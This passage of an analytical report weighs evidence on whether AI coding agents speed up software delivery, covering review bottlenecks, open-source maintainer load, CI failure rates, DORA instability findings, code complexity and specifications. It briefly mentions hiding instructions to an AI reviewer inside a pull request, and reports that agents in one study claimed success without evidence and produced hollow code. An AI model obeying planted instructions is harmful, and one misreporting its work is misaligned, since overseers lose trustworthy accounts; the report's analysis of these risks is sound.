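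Review times at the companies Chen and Stratton studied rose less than the formula implies. In the November version of the paper, pull requests rose by 36%, which would take the reviewer from 7 a week to 9.5 and make reviews take six times as long. The measured increase in review time was 56%. Spare capacity could explain the difference, because a reviewer who started with only 5 pull requests a week would see reviews lengthen by about 55%. Extra staff could also explain it, since adding 14% to the busier reviewer's capacity would have the same effect. The companies did move labour into review, and teams can also pass a pull request to whoever is free.

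Assembled, which sells customer-support software, seems to have started with less spare capacity for review. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. Pull requests had also become 2.5 times as large, and engineers regularly split one project into 20 pull requests that depended on each other.

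Companies can also keep the queue short by checking less. At the company that aimed to double its merged pull requests, the total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so detailed reviewing grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers.

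The company's delays eventually shrank, but mainly because more changes skipped detailed review. Among pull requests that still got a detailed review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before volume rose sharply.

### Why companies can't simply add reviewers

A new reviewer has to know the code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the bottleneck result.

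Engineers acquire that knowledge partly by writing code and discussing it in reviews, and AI is changing both activities. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and surveyed 2,590 others at a large, unnamed software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Of the respondents who compared review before and after AI, 62% said it now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a go-between for other people's language models.

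Reviewers also do work that authors used to do. Authors who wrote a change by hand could usually explain it, but those who generate one with AI may not have read it. In the survey, 49% said they met authors who couldn't explain or justify their changes more often than before AI, while 26% said less often. Reviewers used to save time by reading a reliable colleague's code lightly. That no longer works if they can't tell how closely the colleague checked the code, and one interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's.

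A plausible draft can take longer to check than an obviously bad one, which a reviewer can reject in a minute. One interviewee described an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Developers may use AI for different kinds of changes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of AI writing the code.

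AI has made some parts of review easier. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said that pull-request descriptions lacked context less often than before, while 20% said they lacked it more often. Respondents were also less negative than the interviewees, who had heavier review loads and so probably saw more bad changes.

### Volunteers and outside contributors

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers and can't hire more reviewers. Before AI, an outsider usually had to understand a project well enough to change it, and that effort kept many people away. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes how someone who wants an impressive GitHub profile can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests with fixes, without ever using the software. This takes the contributor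 a few minutes, but the maintainer still has to check the result.

Security reports show how much work this can create. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who found vulnerabilities. In the programme's early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The developers therefore had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. They ended the payments in January 2026, according to *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on tighter limits on outside contributions. Pull requests did not cause curl the same problem, because nobody reviews one until it has passed about 200 automated checks.

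Maintainers accept most of the agents' pull requests that they decide on. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects, with data up to November 2025. Maintainers had merged 77% of them, but the rate varied greatly by agent.

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
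| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Codex accounts for nearly two-thirds of the sample, and the merge rate for the other four agents together is only about 55%. The figures leave out pull requests still waiting for a decision. They also don't separate strangers' contributions from those of a project's own developers, who know what the project needs, so the average could be high even if outsiders submit many bad pull requests. A merge also doesn't mean that the draft was ready as submitted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 84% of 567 Claude Code pull requests, but 45% of those merged needed further changes first.

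Many projects now limit who can submit code. Chiang reports that by February 2026 GitHub let maintainers restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off entirely, and that since June maintainers have been able to cap how many an outsider has open at once. PocketBase, a tool for building apps, has temporarily blocked outside contributors, and the coding agent Kilo Code limits them to three open pull requests each, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). Bans on AI are less common. By 20 November, the website Open Source Says No listed 221 prominent projects. Of these, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others allowed them on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

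Some maintainers who turn outsiders away use agents heavily themselves, so their objection can't be to AI-written code as such. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, gives Flue and tldraw as examples. If a maintainer can produce the same draft with an agent, a stranger's draft saves little work, and the maintainer at least knows what their own agent was supposed to do. But turning outsiders away also excludes newcomers who might have become reviewers. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), one maintainer recalls enjoying beginners' mistakes because they came from a real effort to learn.

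### How many agent pull requests get no human review?

Estimates of how often AI-generated pull requests go without human review conflict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review at all, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. Amplifying's tracker put the share at 54.5% in July and August 2026, though from only 268 pull requests.

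In Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests got more independent review than human ones if the person who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that person counts as an author checking their own work. That person was the only one to examine 40% of agent pull requests.

When one person directs an agent and merges its work, there may be no review queue, in which case waiting for a colleague can't limit releases.

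### Do AI reviewers shorten the queue?

Developers like AI review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used it themselves. Among respondents with experience of it, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 56% of those who had reviewed code before AI said keeping up with the volume had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. People who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not, and using it more often was not linked to less difficulty.

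This result is evidence against the idea that giving everyone an AI reviewer is enough to clear the queue. It doesn't show that AI review is useless, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it, as some interviewees had done, and they might have struggled even more without it.

The queue formula suggests why AI reviewers could help a lot or hardly at all. In the example with 8.6 pull requests a week, a tool that let the reviewer handle 11 a week instead of 10 would cut the average time in review from 3.6 working days to 2.1. But a reviewer who still has to read the whole change and then check the AI's comments may save no time, in which case capacity stays at 10 a week and the delay at 3.6 days. Of the respondents asked, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% found them too wordy or complex that often, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify.

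AI may help more before a colleague sees the change. Respondents were asked to pick the two strategies, other than AI review, that had helped most. They most often chose authors reviewing their own work before submitting it (27%) and giving reviewers more context about the author's intent (26%). An author can use AI for that first review, fix the simple faults and discard false alarms, so the colleague has less to read.

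### Approving changes without a person

Assembled lets AI approve low-risk changes. Codex and Claude Code each review a pull request separately, and another agent compares their reviews with the company's policy. AI can approve a change only if it has a good description, evidence that it works and fewer than 1,000 changed lines. The change also can't introduce a new design pattern or affect sensitive areas such as billing, permissions or passwords. The median automatic review takes eight minutes, and each attempt costs about $3.57 in AI usage.

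Wang says merges had risen only slightly before Assembled introduced the system. It had little effect when it approved only changes to tests, because such changes were too few. After the company widened the policy and opened it to the whole team, automatic approvals reached 43% of merges, and total merges rose to 2.4 times their level before the company adopted coding agents. If both figures cover the same weeks, people approved about 1.4 times as many pull requests as before agents (0.57 × 2.4), and automatic approval accounts for the rest of the increase.

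Merges of large pull requests rose 3.5-fold, although people still had to approve most of them. Wang thinks reviewers could concentrate better once small changes stopped interrupting them. Reviewers may also have had fewer pull requests waiting. If AI takes the low-risk 43% of the 8.6 weekly pull requests in the example, 4.9 remain. If the low-risk ones had taken two hours each and the others five and a half, the reviewer can now handle only 7.3 a week, because the remaining ones take longer. By the queue formula, the average time in review still falls from 3.6 working days to 2.1.

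Assembled's results are encouraging, but they don't show how much automatic approval contributed, because there was no comparison group and people outside engineering, helped by cloud agents, wrote 13% of the pull requests. Engineers also began to shape their changes to suit the policy, for example by splitting large ones, which raises the number of merges. Splitting can't explain the whole increase, since total lines of code also rose 2.8-fold, though wordier code might account for part of the rise in lines. Merges that tidied existing code rose 7.5-fold, while those that added features rose 2.5-fold, so users may not yet see much of the extra work. Bug reports fell by 27%, but Wang cautions that the period was too short to draw firm conclusions.

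### Should mandatory human review end?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes no longer need a human reviewer because agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain code more cheaply than people can. He considers having people review agent-written code a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated software, so his proposal is close to what Assembled does.

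Monperrus's criticism of current practice is stronger than his case for replacing it with AI review. At the company with the doubling target, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment even before volume rose sharply. For those changes, the realistic alternative to an AI's approval is a quick look by a busy colleague. But Monperrus presents no new experiment, and he says it is still unknown how agents compare with people at finding defects and whether an AI reviewer misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request, and he acknowledges that no complete defence exists.

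Review also does more than find faults. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to automate it because reading other people's changes was the main way to follow what was happening in the product. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any piece of code on request. That helps someone who knows what to ask, but a review can alert an engineer to a change they would not have asked about. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with design discussions, mentoring and pair programming. These would take some of the time that automatic approval saves, but teams could schedule them without delaying each change.

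A human reviewer's responsibility is harder to replace. Monperrus compares an AI's approval to an automated test, which can block a release without anyone answering for each result. But unlike a failed test, an approval lets a change through, and somebody has to deal with the consequences if it was wrong. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that as long as people are accountable for software, they need to understand what machines produce. The accountable person need not be a second reviewer. When the LeadDev survey asked who should answer for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% chose the person who requested it and only 14% chose the person who approved it. If the requester has to understand the change well enough to answer for it, automatic approval saves a colleague's time but not the requester's.

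## How much of the gain is lost in testing, integration and repair?

A change that a reviewer has approved can still fail when it is combined with other developers' changes. Most teams guard against this with continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the program and runs its tests. It usually runs whenever a developer uploads new commits to a branch, and again on the main branch after a merge. The second run catches changes that pass separately but fail together. For example, if one developer renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by the old name, the edits merge without a conflict because they touch different lines, but the build breaks. Many teams then hold back other merges until somebody repairs the main branch, which delays developers who didn't cause the fault.

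Clashes become more common when more changes are open at once, because any two can clash. Ten open changes make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Larger changes are also more likely to clash. Suppose a project has 1,000 files and each change edits three of them at random. Any two changes then have a 0.9% chance of editing the same file. If each change edits six files, the chance is 3.6%.

| Open changes | Files edited by each | Pairs | Pairs expected to share a file |
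|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 45 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 190 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 190 | 6.8 |

Doubling both the number and the size of changes produces about 17 times as many overlaps, where two changes edit the same file. Developers edit some files far more than others, which makes overlaps more common than this estimate, though two changes can often edit different parts of one file without trouble. Slow review adds to the overlaps, because a team that receives twice as many pull requests and takes twice as long to review each has four times as many open at once.

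Using several agents doesn't automatically solve this problem. In a test by Stanford and SAP Labs, agents cooperating on two coding tasks were about 30% less successful than single agents doing both, according to Bhati's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a survey of research on coding agents.

Some of the gain can also be lost in deployment. Engineers often release a new version to perhaps 1% of users first, watch for errors, and then extend it to everyone. A rollback usually removes every change in the version, including the good ones. If each change independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a version with 10 changes has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a version with 30 has about a 26% chance. Smaller, more frequent releases reduce the risk for each version, but the company then needs the equipment and staff to test, watch and reverse many more deployments.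 Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after AI helped to more than double its monthly merged changes (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026).

### More test runs, but not on the main branch

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* covers 28.7 million workflow runs on its continuous integration service from September 2025. A workflow is a fixed series of automated steps, such as building a program and then testing it. Average throughput, meaning the number of runs a day, was 59% higher than a year before, but the typical team's throughput barely changed overall. It rose on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, and fell on the main branch.

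| Team's position | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +97% | +85% | +26% |

An average can rise this much while the median hardly moves if the busiest teams grow fastest. If four teams go from 10 runs a day to 10.4 while a fifth goes from 60 to 117, the average rises by 59% and the median by 4%. Usage among CircleCI's customers is about this unequal. The busiest organisation ran roughly 136,000 workflows a day, about ten times as many as the previous year's busiest. That would be 13% of all the runs in the sample.

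The difference between branches may also come from repeated attempts, because a developer who uploads a change, sees it fail and uploads a repair runs the workflow twice for one change. The 15% rise on feature branches could therefore mean more changes or more attempts per change. The fall on the main branch could mean that teams merged less code, or that they merged it in fewer, larger changes.

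CircleCI concludes that fewer than 1 in 20 teams can absorb AI's extra speed without slowing delivery. *More code, less delivery*, a blog post about the report, accepts that integration is a bottleneck but doubts the 1 in 20 figure. It points out that workflow runs are not deployments, and that the report's summary gives the top 5% an average run of six seconds, which is too short to test much. CircleCI may have ranked teams separately on each measure, so the teams with six-second runs may not be the teams with the most runs. Separate rankings would also explain why the top 5% grew by 97% across all branches but by less on each kind of branch.

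The figures also can't isolate the effect of AI, because CircleCI compares one year with the next, has no comparison group of teams without AI, and doesn't report which customers used AI. The company also sells a product meant to remove the bottleneck it describes.

### What failed builds cost

Builds on the main branch also failed more often. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded in September 2025, the lowest share in over five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. These runs usually happen after a merge, although CircleCI describes the failed ones as failed attempts to merge. A run can also fail because of an unreliable test or an expired password, not only because of a bad change. The median time to get a failed workflow passing again rose by 13% to 72 minutes, but on the main branch it fell slightly to 59 minutes, perhaps because teams repaired that branch first.

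Some of this had improved by March 2026. In an update published that July under the same title, CircleCI (2026) put the success rate on the main branch at 76.7%, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. Compared with a year earlier, the median team ran 7.7% more workflows on feature branches and the same number on the main branch.

CircleCI estimates that a team making five changes a day to its main branch loses 250 hours a year if its success rate drops from 90% to 70% and each failure takes an hour to repair. At the median of 1.1 main-branch runs per contributor per day, such a team has four or five people, so the loss is about 3% of their working time. Even if each failure also held up a colleague for an hour, the loss would be about 6%. Repairs to the main branch therefore seem to take too little time to cancel most of the gain from coding agents.

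Repeated attempts before the merge may account for more of the loss. The median team runs workflows on feature branches 3.9 times for every run on the main branch, while the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs average 1.3. CircleCI attributes the difference to better habits at those organisations, such as testing small pieces early. But about a third of their workflows start on a schedule or for some reason other than a developer uploading code. If many of these run on the main branch, they lower the ratio without making any change easier to merge.

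Agents can write tests in addition to code, which ought to reduce the number of attempts. The quality of those tests matters more than their number. Meta built a system that generates tests and discards the useless ones. Bhati reports that 75% of the tests it generated for Instagram could be built, 57% passed reliably, and only 25% exercised any code that existing tests had missed. Bhati also describes an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly affect whether they solved the task.

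### Do teams that use more AI deliver less reliably?

CircleCI's data cover builds but not what happens once software is running. DORA surveys people about that. It measures throughput by how often a team deploys, how long a commit takes to reach users and how fast the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

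DORA's 2024 survey linked every 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. This time, people who used AI more reported higher throughput, but again more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised, because companies are always under pressure to move faster and stability tends to come second.

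The change in throughput may reflect better tools and more practice, but DORA also designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025, which combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how far they trust its output. People whose AI tools work well will trust them more and so score higher on adoption, which could explain part of the apparent benefit.

A correlation in a survey can't establish that AI made deployments fail. A company racing to launch a product might push its staff to use AI and also skip tests, and DORA's statistical adjustments can account only for the differences it asked about. Respondents also judge their own teams' delivery, and developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about their own speed. But the survey covers a broad range of workplaces, including those that would never share their records. In two successive years, heavy AI users reported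 more failures than light users, the opposite of what we would expect if AI generally made delivery more stable.

DORA found that instability went with worse product performance and more burnout regardless of how much AI people used. It was testing a common defence of this trade-off, that teams with AI can repair faults so quickly that instability no longer matters, and found no sign of this.

Most respondents were describing older ways of using AI. In 2025, 61% had never let an agent work in the background without direct oversight. A separate DORA report on AI's return on investment, published in May 2026, describes productivity dipping for one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

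### Does AI leave code that is harder to change?

Code that passes its tests can still slow down later work if nobody can understand it. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University, with some researchers in common, looked for this effect in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* compared 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Agarwal and colleagues used nearly the same method to study projects that began merging or receiving pull requests from AI agents, most of them in spring and summer 2025.

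Both teams scanned each project monthly with SonarQube, a program that flags possible bugs, security holes and awkward code. It also scores complexity, which is how hard the code is for a person to follow. The table shows average changes after adoption, with asterisks marking those that were not statistically significant.

| | Cursor | Agents, projects new to AI | Agents, projects already using AI editors |
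|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Cursor sped up development for only two months, increasing commits by 55% in the first and 14.5% in the second. But the extra warnings and code complexity persisted.

These increases are partly due to projects getting larger. SonarQube's scores are totals for the whole project, so they rise as it grows, even if the new code is as clean as the old. After the researchers accounted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%, which is the better estimate of how much harder the code became to follow.

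The researchers' coefficients also imply that a 42% rise in complexity would later reduce the lines a project adds by about 22%, though the paper's text gives a larger effect for a doubling of complexity than its coefficient implies. In the same model, Cursor nearly tripled the lines added, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. The researchers think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The increase in speed continued in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration, which suggests the project still used it.

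In the agent study, projects that already used AI editors became 43% more complex without adding more lines than before, so growth is a less convincing explanation. However, their complexity had already risen above that of the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. With only 73 comparison projects, complexity may have been following different trends in the two groups anyway. The authors acknowledge this problem, and it makes their estimate the weakest of the three for complexity.

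Complexity scores are also designed for code that people will read. If agents make most future changes, code that is hard for people to read may cause fewer problems than it used to, although reviewers still have to understand it. Neither study includes data from after November 2025, so newer models may write better or worse code.

### Do more faults reach users?

There is conflicting evidence about faults in finished software. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, attributes to DORA's May report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

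The two incident figures don't fit together. If incidents rose 1.6-fold while incidents per pull request rose 3.4-fold (a 242% increase), the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, which would be very odd after a company adopted AI. The figures might be averages across teams of very different sizes, or come from different samples. Either way, the 242% figure is not a reliable measure of how much worse AI-written changes are.

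The post also mentions a much smaller increase in DORA's model, where the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. That increase can produce many more incidents while leaving most of the gain intact. For example, if a company goes from 100 deployments a month to 130, failed deployments rise from 5 to about 8, while successful ones rise from 95 to about 122.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
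| Deployments | 100 | 130 |
| Share that fail | 5% | 6% |
| Failed deployments | 5 | 7.8 |
| Successful deployments | 95 | 122 |

Failures rise by 56%, close to the reported increase in monthly incidents, but successful deployments still rise by 29%. Repairing the extra failures would cancel that gain only if each one took as much work as about ten successful deployments. A fault that corrupts customers' data could take that much work, but one that engineers can roll back in minutes takes far less. The people on call would still notice the extra incidents, which may be why engineers' accounts of AI are often more negative than the output figures.

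Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. A failed build is a fault that a test caught, an incident is one that disrupted a running service, and bug reports mix serious faults with trivial ones. When reviewers catch the extra faults first, those faults add to review time instead of bug counts.

Companies also differ in how carefully they check changes. A company without strict rules like Assembled's could adopt the same agents and see many more failures. DORA's respondents probably include people at both careful and careless companies, so the link it found between AI and instability could come largely from the careless ones.

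Bug reports are a particularly poor guide to security, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years until someone exploits it. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which agent-written code contained more vulnerabilities than code written by people. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the users' commits, and developers threw away the rest before it reached reviewers, tests on the main branch or customers.

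## How much depends on deciding what to build and coordinating the people building it?

Much of the work of making software happens before or alongside coding, such as deciding what a feature should do and keeping colleagues informed. If a faster coding tool doesn't reduce that work, the time it can save overall depends on that work's share of the total.

### How developers spend their time

The consulting firm Bain's *Technology Report* (2025) estimates that writing and testing code takes about 25–35% of the time from first idea to launch. The estimate is based on surveys of large developer teams at companies that sell online software. Bain (2024) wrote that developers spend about half their time on this work. Both figures can be right, because the second covers only developers. In a group of six developers and four other people, such as designers and product managers, work that takes half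 the developers' time takes only 30% of the group's. The first figure may also include weeks when a feature waits for a decision and nobody works on it.

Researchers have asked developers how they spend their time. In *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues analysed 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft before the pandemic. In *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021) asked 192 engineers working from home in spring 2020 about the same 15 activities. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Amdahl's law to the Microsoft shares, assuming that everything else takes as long as before.

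| What counts as coding | Microsoft | Home workers, 2020 | Speed of the whole job if this part goes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 17% | 18% | 1.16 times |
| Also fixing bugs | 31% | 28% | 1.33 times |
| Also testing | 39% | 39% | 1.45 times |
| Also reviewing code | 44% | 45% | 1.54 times |

Which row to use depends on the tool. Autocomplete mostly helps with writing code, while agents can save time on everything down to the third row. People who cite a share below 20% to show that agents can't matter much are therefore using too narrow a definition.

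Other studies put coding at anywhere from 11% to over 60% of developers' time, again largely because they define coding differently. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that they spent only 11% of their time coding. But the survey counted refactoring (tidying up existing code), debugging and writing tests separately, only 8% of those invited completed it, and the company was in the middle of a security drive. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites research that puts coding above 60% when related work such as debugging and refactoring is included. Self-reports don't seem to be wildly wrong, since slides from the University of Zurich report that monitoring software on 20 developers' computers recorded 21% of their time as coding, about an hour and a half a day.

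Most of these figures predate agents. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a very small sample of 21 developers still reported spending 29% of a regular week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

AI can also save time on the rest of the job. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey in which technical staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, rated the AI agents they used. In 89% of the ratings, the person had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. The study doesn't measure how much time this saved on each kind of work, but it suggests that the table is too pessimistic in assuming everything else stays the same.

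### When an agent has to guess

Writing specifications, which set out what the software should do, took only 3% of the Microsoft developers' time and 5% to 6% of the home workers'. Product managers do much of this work, so developers spend little time on it. Specifications still matter more than the time spent on them suggests, because a mistake at this stage can waste all the work that follows.

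Suppose a gym wants its booking app to "let members cancel a class". The request doesn't specify how late they can cancel, whether they get their credit back, or whether the place goes to the next person on the waiting list. A developer writing the feature by hand would probably wonder about the credits within an hour and ask. An agent may decide all three itself and return a working feature the same morning. If it guesses each answer correctly four times out of five, it gets all three right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

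If the agent wrote its tests to match its own guesses, they will pass whether or not the guesses are right. A reviewer who doesn't know the gym's cancellation policy may approve the change too, and the mistake may go unnoticed until members start cancelling five minutes before class. The agent can then rewrite the feature in minutes, but the rework still takes people's time, because a reviewer has to read the code again and someone at the gym has to deal with annoyed members.

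Coding agents do better when they ask users to clarify vague instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) took a standard set of real GitHub issues and created versions with information missing. The models struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones. When they asked the user about the vague ones, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with not asking. Newer models may be better at noticing when information is missing.

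Some of the missing information isn't written down anywhere. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 practitioners. One interviewee explained that a developer can ask a colleague why old code works in a strange way, but an agent has only what someone has recorded. Some teams therefore tell their agents to pause instead of guessing, and 83.5% of survey responses rated asking a person to fill such gaps as effective. Pausing gives up some of the speed, because the agent does no work until someone answers.

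### Does a written specification help?

In specification-driven development, the team tries to settle these questions before the agent starts by writing down what the software must do. The agent produces code and tests from that document, and the team stores the document alongside the code and updates both together. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of tools for this, helps a team write a plain-language description, check for inconsistencies, and produce a list of small tasks for the agent. For the gym, the team might write that members get their credit back if they cancel at least two hours before class. The agent can turn that rule into a test, and a reviewer can check the code against the rule.

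There is very little evidence on whether spec-driven development saves time. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) favour the method in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, but they knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured its effects. They relied mainly on talks, blog posts, early research papers and the tools' documentation.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that careful specification matters more than better models for making AI-assisted software dependable. Farrag reviewed 67 sources and ran a four-month pilot with three teams, but describes the pilot as illustrative and its measurements as approximate. The main pattern in the sources is that individuals work faster, but code reviews take longer and companies deliver no more. A shortage of reviewers would produce the same pattern even if every specification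 were perfect.

Farrag also cites a tool that turns written specifications into tests. Those tests caught 86–100% of deliberately planted faults, which shows that they were thorough, but not that the specifications described the right thing to build or that anyone finished sooner.

A good specification also helps only if the agent follows it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from written requirements, and none came close to meeting the requirements. Some produced code that looked complete but did little when it ran, and some reported success without evidence. In *FlowCheck* (2026), three AI systems each built four small web apps, which researchers checked against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 failures, about two per app. Neither result shows how many failures came from unclear instructions, which a better specification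 could prevent, and how many came from agents not following clear ones.

The closest thing to evidence that written specifications help is Sarkar's finding that Cursor users who asked for a plan first accepted more of the agent's code. But careful developers may be better at both planning and prompting. A proper trial would give the same agents similar tasks with and without a written specification, and count the hours people spent writing it.

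### Coordinating people and agents

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. People who are already busy have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so a team of four has 6 pairs and a team of eight has 28.

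Real teams don't need every pair of people to talk, but coordination still takes a lot of time. Among the Microsoft developers, meetings, email, interruptions and helping colleagues took 34% of the day, twice as much as writing code. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that developers and testers at one international company spent about two hours a day in meetings and conversations about work. Everyone except managers spent more time on unplanned conversations than on scheduled meetings, so cancelling the meetings would save them less than half of that time.

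Brooks's formula counts every pair of people on a team, so eleven people make 55 pairs. It doesn't describe one person directing ten agents on separate tasks, because that person has only ten connections to manage. The limit is the person's attention. If each agent needs six minutes of it an hour, ten agents use up the whole hour and an eleventh adds nothing.

When tasks depend on each other, every pair of agents has to coordinate, because each agent has to know what the others have decided. Cooperating agents did worse than single ones in the test by Stanford and SAP Labs, so they don't seem to have been very good at this. And if five people each direct several agents, there are still ten pairs of people, who now have many more changes to discuss.

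The best measurements of coordination come from the autocomplete era. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used GitHub's own records of Copilot use to study 7,637 active open-source projects in 2021 and 2022. It compared each project that used Copilot with a weighted mix of projects that did not, where the mix had followed a similar trend beforehand.

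| Measure | Change with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +5.9% |
| Developers who had a pull request merged | +3.4% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +2.1% |
| Comments per merged pull request | +6.5% |
| Average time from submission to merge | +8% |
| Pull requests merged within three days | +4.1% |

Song and her co-authors call the time from submission to merge "coordination time". This includes days when a pull request is just waiting, so the 8% increase doesn't mean that people spent 8% more hours coordinating. Comments are a better guide to effort. With 5.9% more merged pull requests and 6.5% more comments on each, the total number of comments rose by about 13%, roughly twice as much as the number of merged pull requests.

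Brooks's formula could explain some of that increase, since 3.4% more contributors means about 7% more possible pairs. But each person in a discussion also wrote 5.9% more comments per pull request, which suggests the changes themselves needed more explanation. Merge times rose more for occasional contributors than for a project's core developers, who know the code better.

Coordination reduced the benefit of Copilot in these projects but did not eliminate it. The projects still merged more work within three days than they would have without the tool, and bug reports per merged pull request did not change significantly. The balance might be different with agents, because they add far more code than autocomplete did.

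People who build agents describe a harsher trade-off. Of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees, 16 said they now implemented things faster and none said they had slowed down. But one warned that a fast individual can slow the whole team by leaving others to deal with large amounts of bad code. Another worked at an organisation where AI-written code had grown from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, and could not say what the extra code was worth in money. Hardly any company could put a price on its lines of code before AI either, so this doesn't show that the extra code is worthless. Each of these two accounts also comes from one person, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

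### Cheap prototypes and smaller teams

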